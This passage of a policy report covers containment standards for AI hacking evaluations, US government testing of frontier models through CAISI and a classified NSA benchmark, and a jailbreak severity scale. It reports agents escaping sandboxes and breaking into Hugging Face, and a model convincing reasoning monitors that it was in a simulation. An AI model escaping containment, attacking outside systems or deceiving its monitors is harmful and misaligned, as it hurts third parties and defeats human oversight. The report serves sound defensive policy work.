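### Draft clauses for a containment standard

These clauses draw on the failures above. The time limits are proposals, and a body adopting them might reasonably choose others.

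- **Authorisation.** Before each evaluation, a named person approves a written list of the systems the agent may attack and the actions it may take, with the consent of the systems' owners. The tester confirms that a permitted solution exists and that no invented company, website or software package shares its name with a real one. The agent's instructions state the limits as orders.
- **Network limits.** The agent has no internet access unless the approver accepts a written reason for it. Otherwise the only outside connection leads to the model. The tester checks this from inside the sandbox before every evaluation, and no run shares accounts, storage or services with another.
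- **Monitoring.** A monitor that has the list of permitted targets watches the agent's commands and network traffic throughout the run, and can block an action before it takes effect. A separate log records everything in a place the agent can't reach.
- **Stop conditions.** A run ends automatically if the agent contacts anything outside the list, tries to leave the sandbox or unexpectedly gains internet access, or if the monitor fails. The agent also has a working command for ending the run itself.
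- **Notice to third parties.** The tester tells the owner of any affected system within 24 hours of identifying it, explains what the agent did and took, and helps to remove anything it left behind.
- **Incident reports.** Within seven days, the tester reports the incident to the model's developer and to a designated public body. A public report follows within 30 days, covering the test, the safeguards that were off, the harm, the cause and the changes. The tester also logs near misses, and an outside investigator examines the most serious cases.

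The wording about orders comes from Anthropic, which now advises telling models "You should not access the internet" instead of saying that they have no access. An order still applies if the environment is misconfigured, whereas a false claim about the environment gives the model a reason to think that everything it finds is part of the exercise.

Monitors should not rely mainly on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors that read this reasoning after the fact, but they missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

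When a monitor stops a run early, testers have to decide how to score it. Suppose a model succeeds in three of ten runs and the monitor stops two others. The success rate is 30% if those two count as failures and 37.5% if testers leave them out. As with cheating, the report should give both figures and describe what the agent was doing when the monitor stopped each run.

The clause on a working stop command follows from the Opus 4.6 case. An agent that tries to stop but can't may well keep looking for other things to do.

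None of this guarantees that a sandbox will contain the model. OpenAI's agents got out of theirs through a previously unknown flaw, so checking the configuration would not have been enough. Anthropic recommends having the model try to escape before the evaluation starts, under close supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. But a model might fail to find a way out in this trial and then find one during thousands of later runs, so a second barrier and a live monitor are still necessary.

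The seven-day limit is demanding but achievable, since UK AISI published its own report in a week. Anthropic's July explanation stood for about six weeks, which shows why a first report should be open to correction. According to The Decoder, METR has urged companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the worst ones.

### Adoption so far, and pressure from the courts

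Anthropic has come closest to getting such clauses adopted. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices covering isolation, checks before the test, explicit limits and live monitoring. Anthropic resumed outside cyber evaluations with these practices in place and follows them itself. However, the practices include no published deadline for telling third parties, and they apply only to tests of Anthropic's models, so a firm that tests for several developers could have to follow a different set of rules for each.

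In August, OpenAI promised to review its rules for outside testers, including those on isolation, stop conditions and notification. It also promised to bring together developers, evaluators and national institutes. Irregular was preparing a white paper on containment. UK AISI has changed its own practice, but its October guidance is not binding. No formal standards body seems to have approved containment clauses for hacking tests by early December 2026.

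Liability may move faster. On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). After a summer of public incident reports, testers would struggle to argue that the next break-in was unforeseeable. A court could compare a tester's conduct with a written standard, which would give careful testers a reason to want one.

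Lawsuits could also make companies less willing to disclose incidents. METR acknowledged that its own investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this concern had influenced some of its drafting decisions. Anthropic found its cases only because OpenAI had published first. If fear of lawsuits had kept OpenAI quiet, the open connection in Irregular's tests might have gone unnoticed for longer. Regulators could reduce the risk of companies staying quiet by requiring incident reports and treating prompt disclosure as a mitigating factor when they set penalties.

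## Adoption by agreement with a government testing centre

A test can spread without a law or a vote in a standards body if one respected tester applies it to every developer. The tester signs voluntary agreements with developers, receives their models before release, runs the same tests on each and tells each developer what it found. Developers then have a reason to run those tests themselves first, so that they don't learn of a bad result from the government shortly before a launch. If a government centre ran the hospital test on models from five developers, all five would probably build a similar test in-house, and the threshold would be in use before any committee had approved it.

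Adoption by agreement works only if developers know what the test measures. CAISI, the American centre, has had access to unreleased models since 2024 but has published little about its criteria and, since June 2026, few results.

### From the AI Safety Institute to five agreements

NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 under a directive from President Biden, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes memoranda of understanding that gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not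 legally binding.

President Trump repealed Biden's order within hours of returning to office, but the institute survived. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI. FedScoop judged that its main role stayed largely the same. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* kept the voluntary agreements, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Lutnick also told CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and to work toward "US dominance" of international AI standards. A foreign regulator could reasonably hesitate to adopt a test from a body with those instructions.

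On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Neither announcement mentions Meta or Amazon, which have their own cyber thresholds, so the centre does not yet test every developer's models by agreement. By October it had been renamed CAISSI, its third name in three years.

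### What the testers get, and what changed as a result

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest official account of CAISI's access to models. CAISI can test models before and after public release, and developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some tests can take place in classified settings. The announcement does not mention any power to delay a release.

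By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of models that had not yet been released. The announcement does not include scores, and a completed evaluation is not necessarily published.

The best-documented results are in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which describes tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI's team found two previously unknown flaws that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The team first thought that OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless, but then combined the flaws with an attack on the agent itself, which worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

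Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI unprotected models, internal documents and early versions of its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. It patched several weaknesses the testers found. In one case it redesigned its safeguards instead of fixing the single flaw, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

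These accounts come from the companies, and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) mostly refers readers to them. All three organisations benefit if the partnership looks successful, but the accounts describe the flaws and fixes in enough detail that real improvement is the most likely explanation.

But the improvements were to product security and safeguards. They don't show that a CAISI measurement of a model's hacking skill has ever delayed or restricted a release.

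The nearest case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected defenders. After Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the government put export controls on both models on June 12, barring access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same software flaws, but the company trained a new classifier anyway. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

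CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is unclear why the models had to be withdrawn. CAISI may have reached a more qualified view than Anthropic's summary suggests, or the withdrawal may have been based on something other than its tests, and a published assessment could have shown which.

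The episode also shows that the arrangement is voluntary only in a limited sense. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described them as "effectively creating a licensing regime". A developer may not feel free to refuse a test if the same department can take its product off the market. Anthropic had also cooperated for nearly two years without learning in advance what would trigger the controls. After they were imposed, it complained that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a newly discovered way around safeguards.

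### How publication stopped

The May announcement was removed from NIST's website within about a week. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* relays a Washington Post report in which a person familiar with the decision blamed sensitivities within the White House. The removal is certain, since Cybersecurity Dive had to replace its link to the page, but the reason for it rests on that one unnamed person. There is no sign that the agreements lapsed.

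On June 9 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story and names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. The pause was to last while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, and CAISI would keep testing internally. It came amid worry that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In her reply to the Journal, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort" but did not address the instruction.

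Members of Congress from both parties objected. In a letter of June 26, Senator Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's work on a classified benchmark, but argued that published findings help outside researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. In August Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked Lutnick to justify the pause, the removal of documents about the agreements, and the loss of two directors.

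The pause was only partial. In July CAISI and UK AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and Khanna (2026) quoted its finding that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. Perhaps officials saw less risk in describing the weaknesses of a Chinese model than those of an American one. If so, most public reports will eventually cover models from outside the agreements, and readers won't be able to compare them with the American models that CAISI tests in private.

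The official reason for the pause has also become less convincing. The White House said on August 3 that it had finalised the order's voluntary testing framework. Other parts of the order may have taken longer, but in November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. No official had publicly explained why the pause continued.

### Who directs the centre

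CAISI lost two directors in three months. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, left in April after only days in the post. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that the White House removed him when it realised he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, gives a milder version with no motive, in which the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall for the job while Burns was still going through the hiring process. The two versions don't strictly conflict.

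Fall resigned on July 20. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a Commerce official as saying the appointment was always meant to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks but had not done so by early November.

On October 12 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage CAISI. If that is right, Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI when he reportedly told it to stop publishing.

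ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of November 8, adds that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources are two former government officials who spoke anonymously. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, and its statement was about Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report he had commissioned on AI risks.

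The evidence for a shift in control is fairly good, because two news organisations reached similar findings a month apart and a White House official gave a reason for the move. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a test result. Critics told the AP they feared officials might change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

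### Why use this route at all

The strongest reason is that CAISI can test the underlying model directly, before criminals have it, whereas outside researchers usually have to work through a product's safeguards. Government testers also know things about real attackers that companies don't. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that companies can't carry out national security tests alone, and Anthropic has praised the testers' knowledge of intelligence work and threat modelling.

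Testing under an agreement is also faster than writing a standard. Victoria Pillitteri, who manages security engineering and risk guidance at NIST, acknowledged in May that the institute's standards can't keep pace with AI. Her group planned to finish its guidance on securing AI systems by 2027. In the ChatGPT Agent case, testers found a problem and the company fixed it long before a standards committee could have agreed on a definition.

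Some of CAISI's advice on how to test AI models has already spread beyond its own tests. Its draft benchmark guidance shaped the international guide of July 2026, and it has worked on evaluation with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government. Edwards mentions another project, with the nonprofit OpenMined, on testing AI systems while keeping data confidential, which could eventually let a developer run a secret government test without either side revealing its own confidential information. Others have much less to copy on which cyber abilities CAISI looks for and what level would worry it.

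### The objections, and terms that would meet them

When the May agreements came out, Devin Lynch, a former director for cyber policy at the Office of the National Cyber Director, wrote that capability tests are only as good as the threat models behind them. Lynch added that CAISI must "define, and publish, what it's testing for, not just who it's testing with". NDTV noted in July that the agency had still revealed little about how it evaluates models.

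The government has a fair case for keeping the test tasks secret, but that case doesn't extend to the criteria, which are what Lynch asked for. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, concedes that classifying the NSA-led benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Published tasks can also leak into training data. For the hospital test, CAISI could publish the wording of the threshold and the 7% pass mark but keep the network secret. A developer would then know what to prepare for, and a critic could argue that 7% is too high.

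Published criteria are also the best protection against political direction. Suppose a model from a favoured company scores 9%, which is over the threshold. An official who wants to clear it could claim that a secret threshold had been 10% all along, but would have to change a published threshold openly. Whether outsiders could notice such a change matters more than whom the testing centre reports to.

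Publishing criteria would not give the centre a legal basis. A president's directive created it and a secretary's statement changed its job, so a later official can change it again, but bills in Congress would establish the centre in law. Hickok argues that the June order should have built a public evaluation standard on CAISI's existing agreements. Some officials thought the order instead gave another group work that CAISI was already doing.

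Voluntary agreements can also be used to argue against stronger measures. Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, recounts that President Trump pulled a draft of the order hours before he was due to sign it in May. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly pointed out that leading developers already let CAISI test their models. Trump still signed an order on June 2, so the argument caused a delay at most, but opponents can use it again whenever Congress considers a binding rule.

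In June Anthropic promised government testers dedicated staff and a significant amount of computing power. This is valuable help for an agency with a budget of $10 million a year, but it makes the agency partly dependent on a company it tests. The agreement should fix the amount of computing power in advance so that the company can't reduce it after a bad result.

Britain's experience suggests that the secrecy is a choice. UK AISI also relies on voluntary cooperation, and its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Yet it publishes scores with their token budgets, and in August it published an embarrassing report on its own agents' behaviour. It is also part of a government, so a minister could presumably tell it to stop. So far developers have kept giving it models while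 it publishes, which weakens any claim that they would cooperate only if the findings stayed private.

A drafter using this route should therefore make the agreement itself require publication. The centre would publish its criteria before testing, and a short summary of each result within, say, 30 days of the model's release. Only a named official could withhold the summary, and they would have to give a written reason and an end date. Developers might accept this, since OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI shortly before the pause, and Anthropic has asked for a "durable, transparent process" and for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

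The agreement should also name a second tester that can take over if the first loses its staff or its freedom to publish. UK AISI is the obvious candidate for an American developer. There may soon be candidates in the United States too, since New York State launched a research centre at SUNY Binghamton in November with a remit to test frontier systems independently (Daws, 2026, *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton*). A state centre would have to earn the same pre-release access, and it probably couldn't get classified information about attackers.

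## The classified US benchmark

CAISI has not said what level of hacking ability in an AI model would worry the US government. Executive Order 14409 leaves that judgement to the NSA and keeps the answer classified. The NSA breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones, so it knows a great deal about real attacks. It also wants the most capable models for its own work.

### The order step by step

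Section 3 of the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this sequence:

1. Three departments had 60 days, until August 1, to write a classified process for measuring models' cyber capability: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST, among others.
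2. The process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials. Developers and researchers see the assessments "as appropriate".
4. A developer may ask whether a model it is building is covered. If so, it may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
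5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The third step is ambiguous. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI*, a commentary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and O'Brien interpret the director's job as deciding which models are covered. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director both sets the standard and judges models by it, so nobody outside would catch a mistake.

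The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. If the partners get the model two weeks before the public, the government could have it for 44 days before public release. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could also offer three days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, an earlier draft had 90 days. David Sacks, who reportedly led the opposition to that draft, said the shorter period let companies comply without delaying releases.

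The order also states that nothing in Section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. This does not ban licensing, because Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

On the day Trump signed the order, Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, objected that the NSA can label a company's model even if the company refuses to hand it over. This objection applies mainly to released models, since the NSA can't test an unreleased one without the developer's help.

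The label can also help defenders. Section 2 directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. A hospital could then use a model to look for the route to its backup server before a gang does. Jam Kraprayoon, a colleague of Rosen and O'Brien, warns that hospitals with small security teams will need more than access to the models.

### The June dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5

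Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its export powers against two Anthropic models. The agencies writing the benchmark still had seven weeks to complete it, so there was no finished threshold that the models could have crossed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | Commerce bars foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic switches both off for everyone |
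| June 26 | Commerce partly lifts the controls for selected trusted partners |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the remaining controls |
| August 1 | Deadline for the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework |

*Complaint* (2026), filed by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for the government's records, alleges that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. It adds that nobody had used this export power to control access to an AI model before, and that the government has not disclosed who the trusted partners were or how it chose them.

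Officials did have a reason to hurry. Someone had shown that users could get around the safeguards, and the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* says officials feared military intelligence services in China or Russia might use the models. The institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, supported the action. If a foreign service could have immediately used the models to attack a power grid, waiting seven weeks for a benchmark would have been reckless.

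But the controls also took the models away from defenders. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.

The new benchmark might not prevent another action like the one in June, because that action followed a failure of safeguards and the benchmark measures hacking ability. Suppose a model takes over the simulated hospital network in 12% of attempts with its safeguards off and 0.5% with them on. The hospital threshold is 7%, so the model is safe to release only while the safeguards hold. If someone finds a way around them, its success rate rises from 0.5% to 12%, but a benchmark run without safeguards gives 12% both before and after. The government would need a second threshold for how hard the safeguards must be to get around, and a deadline for developers to repair them.

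### The August framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the White House announced it on August 3, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that on August 4 officials went through the text with a larger group, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so by September even the companies that had seen it were relying largely on memory, sources told Axios.

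Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that the government would not publish the framework. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, but an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" the framework.

Outsiders' knowledge of the contents comes from people briefed on the meetings. They told Axios that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art abilities and presents national security risks, and that the last two terms are not clearly defined. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, and they asked companies for models as close to release as possible.

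This definition seems to differ from the order's, which relies on a threshold of cyber capability. "State of the art" is relative to the best models of the day. A model released next year could be as good at hacking as Mythos 5 but well behind its newest rivals. It might not be covered, even though it would be as dangerous to a hospital with old software as Mythos 5 is today. Sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to be left out.

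The framework also excludes open-weight models, though Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials might add them later. One practical reason to leave out Chinese open-weight models is that a voluntary American scheme can't make a Chinese laboratory submit anything. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for those models (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

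It is harder to justify leaving out American open-weight models on safety grounds. A developer can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for open-weight models. The NSA can at least run its benchmark on any open-weight model after release, without asking the developer.

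The NSA wants more than the framework offers. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models." He did not say which companies had agreed or whether any had supplied an unreleased model. Defense One noted that "access" could mean testing a model, running a copy on government computers or buying the service. It also cited a New York Times report that the agency was trying out versions of Mythos, partly to see how well they could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

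This gives the NSA two interests in the result, because a high-scoring model is dangerous if criminals get it but useful to the agency if no one else has it. The NSA could therefore benefit from a long period of restricted access even when a quick release to defenders would make the public safer. There is no public sign that this incentive has influenced a decision, but it is a good reason for someone else to review the NSA's designations.

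### The fight over the text since September

By early September, companies still did not know how to start a review or who would carry it out. One source told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounted to telling companies they would know one when they built it. The final text also had no process for reporting incidents to the public, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks before the meeting.

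Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, and sued on September 1. On September 15 the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the government had handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly".

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's fuller answer of October 30. The agencies had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld all of them. One is a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The agencies said they could not release even part of it.

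They cited Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 of the Act, which cover properly classified information, information that another law protects, and privileged internal documents. Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified, though some of the text may be classified or the official may have been careless. Exemption 5 suits an internal draft better than a finished document that officials have shown to a group of companies. A court may accept the government's reasons, but none seems to have ruled on them by early December.

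### The case for secrecy

A realistic test of whether a model can find unknown flaws uses real software, so it may turn up flaws that nobody has fixed. If the NSA published the tasks, it could give attackers a list of targets. Even a general description could show which systems the agency worries about and which techniques it can recognise. Intelligence about foreign hackers improves the threat model, but the NSA can use it only if it stays secret.

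Developers can also train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, which may be part of the reason GPT-6 Astra did so much worse on recent browser flaws than on older ones. Keeping the threshold secret prevents developers from picking a version of a model because it falls just below the limit. A developer that knows the hospital mark is 7% can try several versions and submit the one that scores 6.5%, although it is hardly safer than one that scores 7.5%.

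A private look at a new model also gives the government time to prepare. Semafor's columnist saw strategic value in this head start on cyber offence and defence, which the government would want to keep private anyway. A secret document is also easier to change, and people familiar with the August meeting told Mitchell that the framework was still evolving.

These are good arguments for hiding the tasks and any intelligence behind them. They are weaker arguments for hiding the threshold, because a developer can't easily tune a model to a pass mark on tasks it has never seen. They do little to justify hiding how a company applies for a review, how long the review takes and who decides. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, likewise said there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to "hide how the program works". Protect Democracy is not asking for the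 classified tests or thresholds.

| Information | Risk of publishing it | What the government could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and their targets | Reveals unfixed flaws, and models can train on them | The general kind of task |
| Threshold | Developers may aim just below it | The ability in words, with the exact score kept secret if necessary |
| Framework text | May reveal where models are stored | Everything except storage and security details |
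| Trusted partners | Tells thieves who has the model | The criteria, and the number of partners |
| Decision on a model | May reveal what the model can do | Whether the NSA designated it, and when |

### Accountability, appeals and favouritism

Protect Democracy argues that Congress can't oversee a programme without seeing its terms, and that courts can't review an action they can't identify. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to handle oversight.

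A developer that thinks the NSA has made a mistake has no clear way to challenge it. The order gives companies no right to sue and doesn't mention an appeal. Yet even an honest tester can mislabel a model by chance. Suppose the NSA labels a model as covered if it takes over the hospital network at least once in ten attempts. A model with a 4% chance on each attempt is below the 7% threshold, but it has a 34% chance (1 − 0.96^10) of being labelled. A developer told only that its model is covered can't tell that one lucky run was responsible, but if its security-cleared staff can see the ten results, they can ask for 40 more attempts.

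An appeal could stay secret if the NSA shared the scores, the transcripts and the rules for running the test only with the developer's cleared staff. A reviewer from another agency could then decide the appeal within a week. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed using outside assessors for the evaluations themselves.

Favouritism is harder to check for. The government chose which companies saw the framework and helps choose which organisations get a powerful model early. A bank with early access can repair its systems weeks before its competitors, and a security firm can build products with the model. Protect Democracy, in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), accuses the administration of making companies compete for favourable treatment and of retaliating against AI companies that restricted how it could use their technology. Smaller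 and open-source laboratories told Nolan they feared customers would prefer "government-approved" models from large companies.

No evidence has emerged that a company got an easier review because of its connections. But secrecy would hide such evidence, so its absence is not very reassuring. Published criteria for trusted partners would help most here, because a rejected bank or security firm could check whether it met them.

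In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that few clear rules limit the government's power to punish AI companies, and that this endangers constitutionally protected expression. Publishing the framework would not solve that problem, because the June controls came from a separate law. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that until Congress acts, American developers can lose their flagship products with little warning.

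### Whether the review now amounts to approval

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) criticizes the scheme as a de facto licensing system, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, used similar words in August.

They have some evidence. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), OpenAI agreed in late June to the government's request to limit its forthcoming models to government-vetted partners, although there was no public order. It then worked closely with officials before launching GPT-5.6 on July 9. Later that month, Google said it had given the government a cyber model before release. All this happened before the framework existed and within weeks of the Anthropic shutdown.

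A licence, however, is permission a developer must have before releasing a model. No developer seems to have said publicly that the government refused a release under the framework, and none is known to have tested what happens if it declines a review. Kosiba's remarks did not establish that the programme was running. The public record therefore shows officials influencing releases, backed by a strong threat, but it does not show a working approval system.

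That threat could still make a voluntary review very hard to refuse. Suppose a new model would earn $20 million a day, and a review that overlaps with other launch work would delay it by two days, costing $40 million. A shutdown of 18 days, as long as the one in June, would cost $360 million. The company would do better to accept the review if refusing would raise the chance of a shutdown by more than 40/360, or about 11 percentage points. If the review delayed the launch by the full 30 days, it would cost $600 million, and the company would do better to refuse even if a shutdown were certain. Sacks was therefore right that the shorter period matters, but a shorter period also makes informal pressure more likely to work.

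Government purchasing could add to the pressure. A federal agency might buy only from developers that had taken part, and other customers might adopt the same condition. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become standards that everyone is expected to meet, and compares this one with California's certification of companies that sell AI to the state. Companies clearly value federal sales, as Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that they were pitching ideas to keep getting contracts. If the company above also risked losing a $360 million contract, it should accept the review once refusing raised the chance of losing both by about 6 percentage points.

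The Pentagon has already used its buying power against an AI developer. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined to relax limits on some military uses of its models. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The dispute was about how the military could use the models and had nothing to do with testing, but it shows that a court can restrain the government when it uses its buying power this way.

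No public example exists yet of a federal contract that requires a developer to join the framework, and purchasing would have little effect on a company that sells nothing to the government. The argument that purchasing makes the scheme compulsory is therefore a reasonable prediction, but export controls have been the stronger pressure so far. A written contract condition might be an improvement, because companies could read and challenge it.

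### Models used only inside companies

The America First Policy Institute points to a gap in the order. Developers use new models internally for weeks or months before anyone outside gets them, and the institute estimates that in early 2026 these models were about two months ahead of the public ones. The government's access is timed from a planned release to trusted partners, so if a developer never plans a release, the 30 days never begin. A company could keep its best hacking model for its own researchers, and a foreign spy on its staff could use or steal it.

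The order lets developers ask about models "under development", so it does not exclude internal ones. But in August officials asked for models close to release, which widens the gap. The framework reportedly limits employees' access during the review, and Nolan took this to include the developer's own staff. Even if he is right, the limit starts only when the company submits the model.

The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence for the institute's concern, because an unreleased model was partly responsible. O'Brien also wants the benchmark to cover powerful internal models, whatever the company plans to do with them.

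The institute proposes three remedies: extend the voluntary framework to internal models, require the largest companies to give access to them, or have companies report regularly on what their best internal models can do. Monthly reports would be the easiest to start. If a model is equally likely to cross the threshold on any day of the month, the government would learn of it about 15 days later on average, instead of two months or more. But an agent can do serious harm in 15 days, so companies should report a crossing immediately and everything else monthly.

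All three remedies share a weakness because the institute would require disclosure only when a model matches or beats the company's own best. A small company whose best model scored 2% on the hospital test would have to disclose one that scored 3%, well below the 7% mark, but a leading company whose best model scored 60% would not have to disclose one that scored 50%. A fixed threshold would work better. Companies would have to report any internal model that scores above 7%, even if they never plan to release it.

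## Industry schemes and independent assessors

Companies can also spread a standard among themselves. A few developers agree on a test and publish their results, and then customers ask other developers for the same figures. Business software already works this way. A firm that stores other companies' data often pays an accountant for a SOC 2 report on how well it protects that data, because large customers may not sign without one.

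Something similar is starting for AI. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the accountants' institute AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. It combines SOC 2 reports with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that sixteen companies voluntarily promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish how they would test for severe risks and limit them. Four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such policies, each with its own thresholds.

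### The jailbreak severity scale

The main industry attempt at a shared cyber standard in 2026 concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards. It grew out of the June dispute over Fable 5, when Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was drafting a scoring scheme with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other Glasswing partners. People use the scheme to rate a jailbreak that someone has already found. It has no tasks for a model to attempt, although Axios called it a benchmark.

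Anthropic published an early draft in July under the name Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Raters score each jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or help that greatly speeds up experts.
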